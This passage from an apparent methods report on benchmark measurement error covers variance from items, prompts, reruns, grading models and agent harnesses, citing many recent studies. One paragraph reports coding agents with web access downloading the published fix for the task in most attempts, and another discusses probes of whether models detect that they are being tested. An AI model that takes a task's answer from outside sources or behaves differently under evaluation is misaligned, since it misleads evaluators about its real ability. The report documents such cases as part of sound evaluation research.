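The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the item scores, accounts for the sampling of items but not for the condition component. On the 200-item benchmark with one prompt and one run, its standard error is 3.32 points instead of the correct 3.87 for similar prompts, so it contains the true value about 91% of the time instead of 95%. On 2,000 items, its standard error is 1.05 instead of 2.26, and it contains the true value only 64% of the time. The interval therefore becomes less reliable as the benchmark grows, even though the estimate becomes more accurate. Messing's simulations show the same decline in coverage as the number of items grows.

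Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate replicate error, because this can turn replicate error into item variance, which reruns can't reduce. In Miller's example of a true/false test, the model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the items right on every run. The item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run before the change.

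Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances of success range from 1/3 to 1, average accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. For tests where the model's first word is its answer, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the score, which removes replicate error without changing the temperature.

### Comparing two models

Many evaluations are meant to show which of two models is better. If both models take the same items, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice the scores' covariance, so a positive correlation between the scores makes the comparison more precise.

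In Miller's fictional mathematics test, the model that scores 65.5% has a rival that scores 63.0%, with the same standard error of 0.7 points. If the scores were independent, the difference of 2.5 points would have a standard error of 1.0. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same questions, it falls to 0.7. That halves the variance. (Elsewhere Miller puts the saving at this correlation at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

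Shared prompts cancel in the same way, to the extent that they help or hurt both models equally. When both models take the same N items under the same C conditions, the item effects, condition effects and interactions common to both drop out. If the remaining components are equally large for the two models, this leaves:

Variance of the difference = 2 × [model-by-item/N + model-by-condition/C + model-by-item-by-condition/(NC) + replicate/(NCR)]

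The model-by-item component measures how much the models differ in which items are hard for them, and the model-by-condition component measures how much they differ in which conditions they do best under. Brennan's 1992 module describes such interactions as changes in rank order, as when candidates rank differently on one essay topic than on another. In its example, the standard error of a candidate's mark is 0.35 when the mark is treated as an absolute level and 0.30 when it is compared with other candidates' marks.

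Returning to the 200-item benchmark, suppose that each model's item component of 0.16 consists of 0.12 that both models share and 0.04 specific to each. Suppose also that the specific parts are 0.0002 of the condition component and 0.02 of the interaction. Replicate errors are always separate. The standard errors of the difference, in points, are then:

| Comparison | One prompt | Five prompts | Unlimited prompts |
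|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy, separate items and prompts | 5.48 | 4.34 | 4.00 |
| Generalized accuracy, same items and prompts | 3.61 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Benchmark accuracy, same items and prompts | 3.00 | 1.34 | 0 |

Testing two models on the same items and prompts improves the comparison more than going from one prompt to five while using separate items for each model. Small differences can still be hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues compared models on the same problems and couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking at the 95% level.

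More items can't remove the model-by-condition component. In the example, a comparison under a single prompt has a standard error of at least 2 points no matter how many items the benchmark contains, while using five prompts lowers that minimum to 0.9. If a prompt helps one model and hurts the other, subtracting their scores increases the error from this source instead of cancelling it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks graded by language models. If the graders favour different systems, only adding graders will reduce the error from that disagreement.

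### Rankings that change with the prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured a case where most of the variation lies in how each model responds to each prompt. It examines probe scores, which researchers calculate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations for prompts that announce a test, do the same for prompts that look like ordinary use, and take the difference between the two averages. The score measures how well this difference separates other test prompts from ordinary ones. Earlier studies used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and reached opposite conclusions.

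Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs, and kept the task text identical. Noël then tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with all 36 pairs. The score rose with model size under 21 pairs and fell under 15, so a researcher who used only one pair could have reported either trend. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94.

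Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the score variance. The model-by-prompt component was 13.4 times the model-by-item component, so the models' ranking depended far more on prompt wording than on the choice of items.

Noël summarised the consequences with the generalizability coefficient, which is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance that affects their ranking. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. The coefficient was 0.018 with a single pair of prompts. Unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompts would have raised it to 0.541. Adding prompts alone could not have raised it to 0.80 with these four models, because some of the error came from the items. Noël estimates that about nine pairs of prompts would be enough to reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as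 the published scores suggest.

A low coefficient can mean that the measurement is poor or that the models are alike, which is one reason Brennan (2003) advises reporting error variances alongside it. Both explanations apply here. Averaged over all 36 pairs, the four models' scores spanned only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published results.

Four models are also too few to estimate the coefficient precisely. Noël repeated the test on two other model families, and the coefficients for the three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. In all three, the model-by-prompt component was larger than the model-by-item component. The prompts were deliberately varied, so the size of the prompt effect partly reflects the design of the prompt set.

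Probe scores also don't measure capability, so these figures don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks. Messing found a very different pattern on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with four prompt variants. All the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while the model-by-item interaction made up 10.5%. More items would improve a comparison on MMLU much more than they would improve a comparison of probe scores.

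Sometimes the ranking depends mainly on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed five models with four scaffolds (harnesses) and four safety benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance, so a model's position depended heavily on the benchmark. Running more scaffolds on the same four benchmarks would not have reduced the error from the choice of benchmark. With so few models, the coefficient was again very uncertain. Its estimates in three alternative analyses were 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58, each with an interval that included zero.

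## How correlated are prompts and repeated answers in practice?

Early studies of prompt wording suggested that a model's results under one prompt poorly predict its results under another. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changes in formatting alone, such as casing, spacing or separators, could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Most later measurements imply fairly high correlations between prompts, although the studies disagree about how much wording matters.

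### Rankings under reworded instructions

Mizrahi and colleagues studied whether rewording an instruction changes which model ranks best. For two of their three benchmarks, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write paraphrases, kept about 175 to 240 valid ones per task, and ranked the models under each. They compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With this many paraphrases, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of paraphrases.

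On ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks from BIG-bench Hard, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Tiny edits could have opposite effects on closely related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

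The models in these rankings date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 15 billion parameters. Mizrahi and colleagues marked the BIG-bench answers by exact string matching, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong. A paraphrased prompt could therefore lower a model's score by changing how the model worded its answers, even if the model solved just as many items.

### How much of the spread comes from grading?

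Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates, and scored the results in two ways. The rigid method used fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, it took the option the model gave the highest probability, and for open questions, it extracted an answer from the text or counted matching words. In the other method, a second language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

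On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the open model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between two templates, using the same models for both methods.

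| Benchmark | Number of models | Rigid grading | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about long texts) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59 for NarrativeQA under rigid grading. On a sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, only the judge was available, and the correlation was 0.81.

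The instability came from fixed rules that missed correct answers. The rules for MATH simplify mathematical expressions and recognise equivalent ones, and they gave rankings as stable as the judge's. This suggests that fixed rules are not a problem in themselves.

However, the comparison on the multiple-choice benchmarks changes how answers are elicited as well as how they are graded. One method reads off the most probable option, while the other has the model write an answer for a judge to mark. Some of the improvement may therefore come from eliciting answers better. The correlations are also coarse, because with only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8.

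Rigid grading can't explain every early finding either. Mizrahi and colleagues saw the least agreement on the word tasks, which they graded with the benchmark's official script rather than exact matching. That script may have been rigid in other ways, though.

Rankings can also be stable under a rigid method if the models differ enough. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five paraphrases, and took the most probable first token as the answer. Rankings stayed fairly stable, but accuracy fell significantly when paraphrases replaced the original questions. Average accuracy on the original benchmarks ranged from 24% for the weakest models to 87% for the strongest. Paraphrasing would have to change scores a lot to reorder models that far apart, whereas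 a shift of a point or two can reorder four similar models.

### Converting agreement into effective conditions

Rank correlations describe the order of several models, but the effective number of conditions depends on how often an item gets the same result under different prompts.

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues collected one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates and had people mark the 600 answers. They then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all templates give the same result on every question and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For right-or-wrong results on many items, kappa is close to the intraclass correlation.

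Kappa ranged from 0.67 on GPQA Diamond to 0.79 on SimpleQA. With these values, the formula for the effective number gives 1.2 to 1.4 effective conditions for the 12 templates.

This conversion is an approximation based on 50 questions and one model per benchmark, and it applies to accuracy on similar items under these templates. Generalizing to other templates would lower the correlation, as in the earlier 200-item example. But Gemma-2's average scores under the ARC-Challenge templates had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, compared with 2 points in that example, so correcting for this would matter only on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

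A stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Gemma-2's result changed under at least one of the 12 templates for 14% of ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of GPQA Diamond questions. On ARC-Challenge, the gains and losses mostly cancelled, so the average hardly moved.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. When Hua and colleagues pooled all six sets of questions, kappa was 0.81, higher than on any single benchmark. This is probably because the pooled questions differ more in difficulty, so more of the total variance lies between items. A correlation measured on a benchmark with questions of varied difficulty will therefore tend to be too high for a more uniform benchmark, even if the prompts affect the model in the same way on both.

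### Repeated answers to one prompt

Evaluators often rerun one prompt instead of writing new ones. Bay and Yearick measured the correlation between repeated answers in published logs that contain up to 10,000 answers per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.47 for Llama-3-8B and 0.41 for Llama-3-70B. On MATH, it was 0.48 and 0.61, respectively. At these correlations, even an unlimited number of answers per problem would provide only as much information as 1.6 to 2.5 independent ones. The estimate of 0.41 is the least certain of the four, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.54.

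The model generated these answers independently of one another. The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between the problems. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance in the other half. On any given problem, getting the first answer right doesn't change the model's chance of getting the second one right.

Now suppose someone draws an item at random without knowing which half it comes from. The first answer has a 50% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the probability that the item is easy rises to 90%, so the chance that the second answer is also correct rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The two answers are correlated because both depend on the item's difficulty, which the observer doesn't know.

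The items' success rates have a variance of 0.16 and a single result has a total variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's calculations, the correlation would be 0.33. All four correlations from the logs are above 0.33.

Bay and Yearick used a second log to check whether answers also depend on the session in which the model gives them. The small model Llama-3.2-1B answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. For a given problem, the correlation due to differences between sessions was only about 0.0007. The correlation across the whole benchmark was 0.401, nearly all of it due to differences in difficulty between problems.

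These two correlations apply to different targets. Bay and Yearick conclude that 10,000 answers to one problem are worth about two independent ones for estimating benchmark accuracy, which is true for what this report calls generalized accuracy. For accuracy on a fixed set of problems, the relevant correlation is 0.0007, and 256 answers to a problem are worth about 217 independent ones.

### Repeated classifications and estimates

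Language models that classify text show even higher correlations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* covers seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, whether each response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On a set where half the responses were correct, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the ceiling on the equivalent number of independent ratings ranged from 1.04 to 3.13.

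The researchers calculated these correlations separately for correct and incorrect responses, because a competent classifier would otherwise produce a high correlation just by telling the two apart. The remaining correlation reflects a model's tendency to misjudge the same items repeatedly. Model size made no obvious difference to the correlation, which under the benchmark's standard prompt was 0.885 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.878 for one with 26 billion.

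The paper describes its finding as a failure of independence, but the finding fits Bay and Yearick's explanation. Ratings are not independent once the true label is known. In the beta-binomial model that the paper proposes instead, each item has its own probability of a positive rating, and the ratings are independent given that probability. Troublesome items are hard to identify. The researchers asked the models to rate each item's difficulty, but these difficulty ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variance, and less than 15% for most models.

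An evaluator could also request several answers in one reply. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, studied numerical estimates from models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When a model gives five estimates in one reply, each can be influenced by the earlier ones, so they are not independent samples. In one example, five estimates of a probability ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Asked separately for a single estimate, the same model answered 2%.

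In a later experiment, Jhang compared a plain average of the five estimates with one that used the model's own weights. On three measures of error, the two differed by less than 0.07 percentage points. Asking the model to supply weights increased the same errors by 2.1 to 3.9 points, so the wording of the request had a much larger effect than the way the estimates were combined. The weights may have made so little difference because the estimates were nearly identical, or because the weights carried no useful information. These figures are changes in error, not correlations, so they can't be converted into an effective number.

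### Evidence that wording still matters

*Brittlebench* appears to contradict Hua and colleagues. It alters the questions of established benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, newlines, personas and paraphrases. It then divides the variance in right-or-wrong results into a part due to differences between items and a part due to changing the prompt for the same item. Prompt changes accounted for about half the total variance for most open-weight models and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

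One minus the prompt share is roughly the correlation between conditions. A share of 25% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.75, which makes 12 conditions equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, within the range of 1.2 to 1.4 calculated from Hua and colleagues' data. On this measure, the two papers' results for the stronger models are much the same, although one paper calls models brittle and the other calls them robust. Even for the open-weight models, where the correlation is about 0.5, 12 conditions are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

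*Brittlebench* uses one run per condition, so its prompt share includes random variation between runs and is an upper limit on the effect of wording. Its benchmarks also mostly require an answer letter, so part of the variation may come from responses in an unexpected format.

The effect of changing a prompt depends largely on the kind of change. The worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. Paraphrasing lowered the open-weight models' scores by 1.2 points at most, but padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or newlines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 21.6. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points to the worst paraphrase when running with minimal reasoning. Hua and colleagues used only clean templates, so their study could not have detected the effects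 of typos.

*Brittlebench* also reports that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Swapping two adjacent models counts as a change, though it leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. For questions asked without worked examples, the average correlation ranged from about 0.63 for some kinds of padding to 0.91 for the mildest prompt changes.

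### Creative tasks and grading prompts

Prompts had a much larger effect in a test of creativity. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, nearly as much as the choice of model (41%), but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas.

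Five of the ten prompts changed the strategy, for example by giving the model a creative persona, an example or a list of things to avoid. Under Messing's rule, these would be separate design factors rather than variants of one prompt. Several of them asked for original ideas, so their effect on originality is unsurprising. The study also used only one task, so it can't measure variance between items, and its 36% isn't comparable with the shares in *Brittlebench*.

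Within a single model, prompts and their interaction with the model account for about 82% of the variance in originality, and run-to-run variation accounts for the rest. Runs under the same prompt are therefore highly correlated. Ten of them give about as much information as 1.2 independent runs about the model's average originality across prompts like these. An evaluator who wants to estimate that average would do better to run ten different prompts once each.

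The lowest agreement between paraphrases comes from models that grade other models' work. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five grading models an original instruction and four paraphrases for each of several kinds of judgment, with the temperature set almost to zero. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 when they repeated a fixed prompt five times and averaged 0.40 across paraphrases. (The paper's text also gives 0.24 for the same drop, but its results by task average 0.40.) Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

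Agreement depended strongly on the task. Kappa was 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from the supplied evidence, 0.47 for judging whether it is correct, and 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a dialogue response.

Some of these values exaggerate the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale as just as different as 1 and 10. Low values on such scales therefore don't imply equally low correlations. The yes-or-no judgments about dialogue avoid this problem. Their average kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, which makes five paraphrases roughly as informative as 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones.

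This instability seems less of a problem for Hua and colleagues' argument that prompts matter little. They also relied on a grading model, but they gave it the correct answer, so it only had to decide whether the response matched. Its decisions closely agreed with those of human markers, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same rank correlation on ARC-Challenge (0.96 compared with 0.95). The choice of judge did affect the results of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it graded its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

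### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different kinds of conditions and reported different statistics. To put them on a common scale, the table shows how many independent conditions or answers would be equivalent to ten like those in each study, where the results allow this calculation. The values are approximate and apply to averages over similar items under the conditions tested.

| Source | What varied | Correlation | Worth of ten |
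|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Clean prompt templates | 0.67–0.79 | 1.2–1.4 |
| *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Typos, padding, paraphrases | up to about 0.75 | 1.3 or more |
| *Brittlebench*, most open-weight models | Typos, padding, paraphrases | about 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Bay and Yearick | Reruns of one prompt | 0.41–0.61 | 1.5–2.1 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Reruns of one prompt | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
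| Subasic and colleagues, yes-or-no judgments | Paraphrased grading prompts | 0.26–0.39 | 2.2–3.0 |

In these studies, testing under ten conditions never gives more information than about three independent conditions would. None of these studies varied the harness, which may change results more than wording does.

The table isn't evidence that new prompts are more alike than reruns, because Hua and colleagues effectively ran the models at temperature zero, which raises the correlation, while the reruns used random sampling. When Subasic and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 and repeated one fixed prompt, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39, about the same as their average across paraphrases at a temperature near zero. An evaluator who runs each prompt once at an ordinary temperature could easily mistake random variation for sensitivity to wording.

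Task type accounts for much of the remaining difference. The prompt can do little to change what counts as success on a question with one correct answer. But a paraphrase can shift the standard a model applies when judging quality, and a request for original ideas changes the task itself.

The evidence that newer models are less sensitive to wording is weaker than it looks. On ARC-Challenge, with Gemini as judge, GPT-4.1-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across templates, compared with 1.0 for the older Llama 3.1 8B. But GPT-4.1-mini got 96% of the questions right and Llama 83%, and scores near 100% have less room to vary. The difference in accuracy alone would be enough to halve the spread. *Brittlebench* gives better evidence of improvement because it measures sensitivity as a share of each model's total variance, and that share is lower for the two commercial models.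 Both models date from 2025. Subasic and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.1, but they report how well its scores agreed with GPT-4o's, which doesn't show whether it is less sensitive to wording.

Which task appears more sensitive to paraphrasing can depend on the statistic used. Subasic and colleagues had one grading model rank four others under five paraphrases. The rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.18 across paraphrases when the task was to judge correctness, but they were identical on one set of open-ended dialogues. Agreement on individual items, however, was higher for correctness (0.47) than for open-ended responses (0.28). The four models may have scored closer together on the factual questions, so that small changes were enough to reorder them.

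The share of variance due to prompts is just as easy to misread. *Brittlebench* attributes over half the variance on MMLU to prompts because it counts individual answers. Messing's figure of 2.7% is for an average over many items, where most changes on single items cancel out.

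## Do agent harnesses vary more than prompts?

Most of the conditions discussed so far changed only the text a model reads before it gives a single answer. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps and depends on its harness at each one. Swapping the harness may change the score by no more than a rerun would, or by tens of percentage points.

### What a harness changes

A harness determines which tools the model has. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three harnesses for programming. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and much longer instructions. The instructions and tool descriptions that accompany every step take up about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

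The harness also manages the model's memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task can exceed that limit. When it does, Claude Code and OpenCode summarise the record, which is known as compaction. mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole record and stops when it no longer fits, which ended 11 of one model's 45 attempts at a set of hard tasks.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle interruptions. If a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. The harness and the computers it runs on also limit steps, tokens, memory and time.

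A paraphrase changes none of this, so the model has the same information and the same means of solving the task. Changing the harness or settings can alter the task itself. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix that the software's developers had already published in 71% of their attempts. Because those runs tested whether a model could find a fix rather than write one, Liu and Han discarded them and blocked web access.

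### Rankings on Terminal-Bench

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents version 2.0 of a benchmark with 89 command-line tasks for agents. The intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses to estimate how much a harness helps or hurts one model relative to the others. This model-by-harness component had an estimated standard deviation of 3.5 points.

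When the 17 models are ranked by score, the published intervals separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs. Messing's intervals, which include harness variation, separate none.

Harness variation may not be the only reason, because Messing's intervals also treat the 89 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. The two models in each of the four pairs may well differ on these 89 tasks under Terminus 2, the harness used for the ranking. But harness variation alone would make most close rankings uncertain. If two models run under one harness, a harness component of 3.5 points gives their difference a standard error of 4.9 points (3.5 times the square root of 2). The 95% interval would then extend at least 9.7 points on either side, however many tasks the benchmark had. Averaging over six harnesses would lower that minimum to 4.0 points.

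Scores on the public leaderboard vary more than this component suggests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% with the Terminus 2 harness and 78.4% with SageAgent, and that GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6% across harnesses. Six harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points would span about 9 points on average. The leaderboard gaps also include any advantage a harness gives to all models and the effects of different settings, whereas Messing estimated the 3.5 points from runs with matching settings.

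Prompts made less difference in Messing's MMLU test, where average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. But wording may matter more in agent tests than on multiple-choice questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on tests of 14 models, reports that agents often handle technical faults such as timeouts well but fail when their instructions are reworded.

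### Time and memory limits

Much of the gap between two harnesses can come from speed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models in Terminus 2 and in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With limits 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

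More than half of all failed attempts at the standard limits ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, though different models ran in each harness. Some of Messing's 3.5 points may therefore reflect how fast a model works in a particular harness rather than whether it can solve the tasks at all.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, using six settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced.

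Raising resources to about three times the recommended amounts mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, and didn't significantly change the success rate. Beyond that, crashes fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4 points, because the model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. An evaluator could reasonably average over settings up to about three times the recommended amounts. Above that, scores increasingly depend on how well an agent uses abundant resources.

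### Do different harnesses solve the same tasks?

Liu and Han ran seven models in all three of their harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, and repeated many runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of results. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

These percentages convert to correlations. If two runs have the same pass rate p and disagree on a share d of the tasks, the correlation between their results is 1 − d/[2p(1−p)]. On a larger set of 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed about 83%, and swapping its harness changed 7 to 8% of the results, so the correlation was about 0.72 to 0.75. The correlation between reruns with the same harness was 0.72 to 0.79. Nearly all the disagreement between harnesses therefore came from the randomness of single runs.

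At these correlations, ten harnesses would provide as much information about accuracy on similar tasks as about 1.3 independent ones. The figure is about the same for the clean prompt templates that Hua and colleagues tested.

The harnesses also didn't seem to have a consistent advantage on particular tasks. For two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks that one harness in a pair solved and the other didn't, in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on five of these 12 tasks. When they compared the two models under one harness, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 such tasks. These counts are small, but they suggest that which tasks get solved depends more on the model than on the harness.

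Average scores were also close. Across four models on the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. But some models did much better or worse in one harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In 34 of its OpenCode attempts, a reply reached the length limit and OpenCode did not continue it. Of those attempts, 33 failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but the gap was under 2 points on the larger set.

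A single run can make such differences look more certain than they are. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When the two runs were combined, no difference was significant.

### Specialised and general harnesses

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also reports little difference between harnesses. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and seeing the result, and GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and executes the highest-rated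 one. It then retested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

To gauge the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant. METR also found that raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

These results don't show that the harnesses are equally good, because the test could have missed a small difference. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 the reverse. One possible reason the specialised products had no clear advantage is that people usually use them interactively, while METR ran them without a user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

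*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger gaps. GAIA's questions require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace gave five models 139 questions, with three attempts each, in three harnesses: ReAct, one in which the model writes a full plan before acting, and one that splits the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst when Starace excluded attempts ended by a software fault. The gap was 14 points when those attempts counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Harness effects differed significantly between models, as they did in Liu and Han's study.

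The ReAct harness used different web tools from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than the planning. Also, the gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone would make it positive even if the harnesses were equally good.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The score compares the model's use of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives scores of 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

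With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the record gets long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
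| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the harnesses still differ by 36 points at maximum effort. Effort level affected scores greatly with the Standard harness but barely with the Provider Adapter, where scores were close to the maximum at every level.

An earlier test by the model's developer helps explain why memory matters so much here. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every step. When the harness kept the reasoning and compacted the record, the model's score on the public games rose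 from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores with separate labels.

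Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, an average of 81.3%. If the two harnesses were treated as random draws from one family, that average would have a standard error of 18.6 points. Testing more harnesses would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't measure Astra's performance in either setup.

Mixing the two scores also distorts comparisons between models. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

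### When conditions may be averaged

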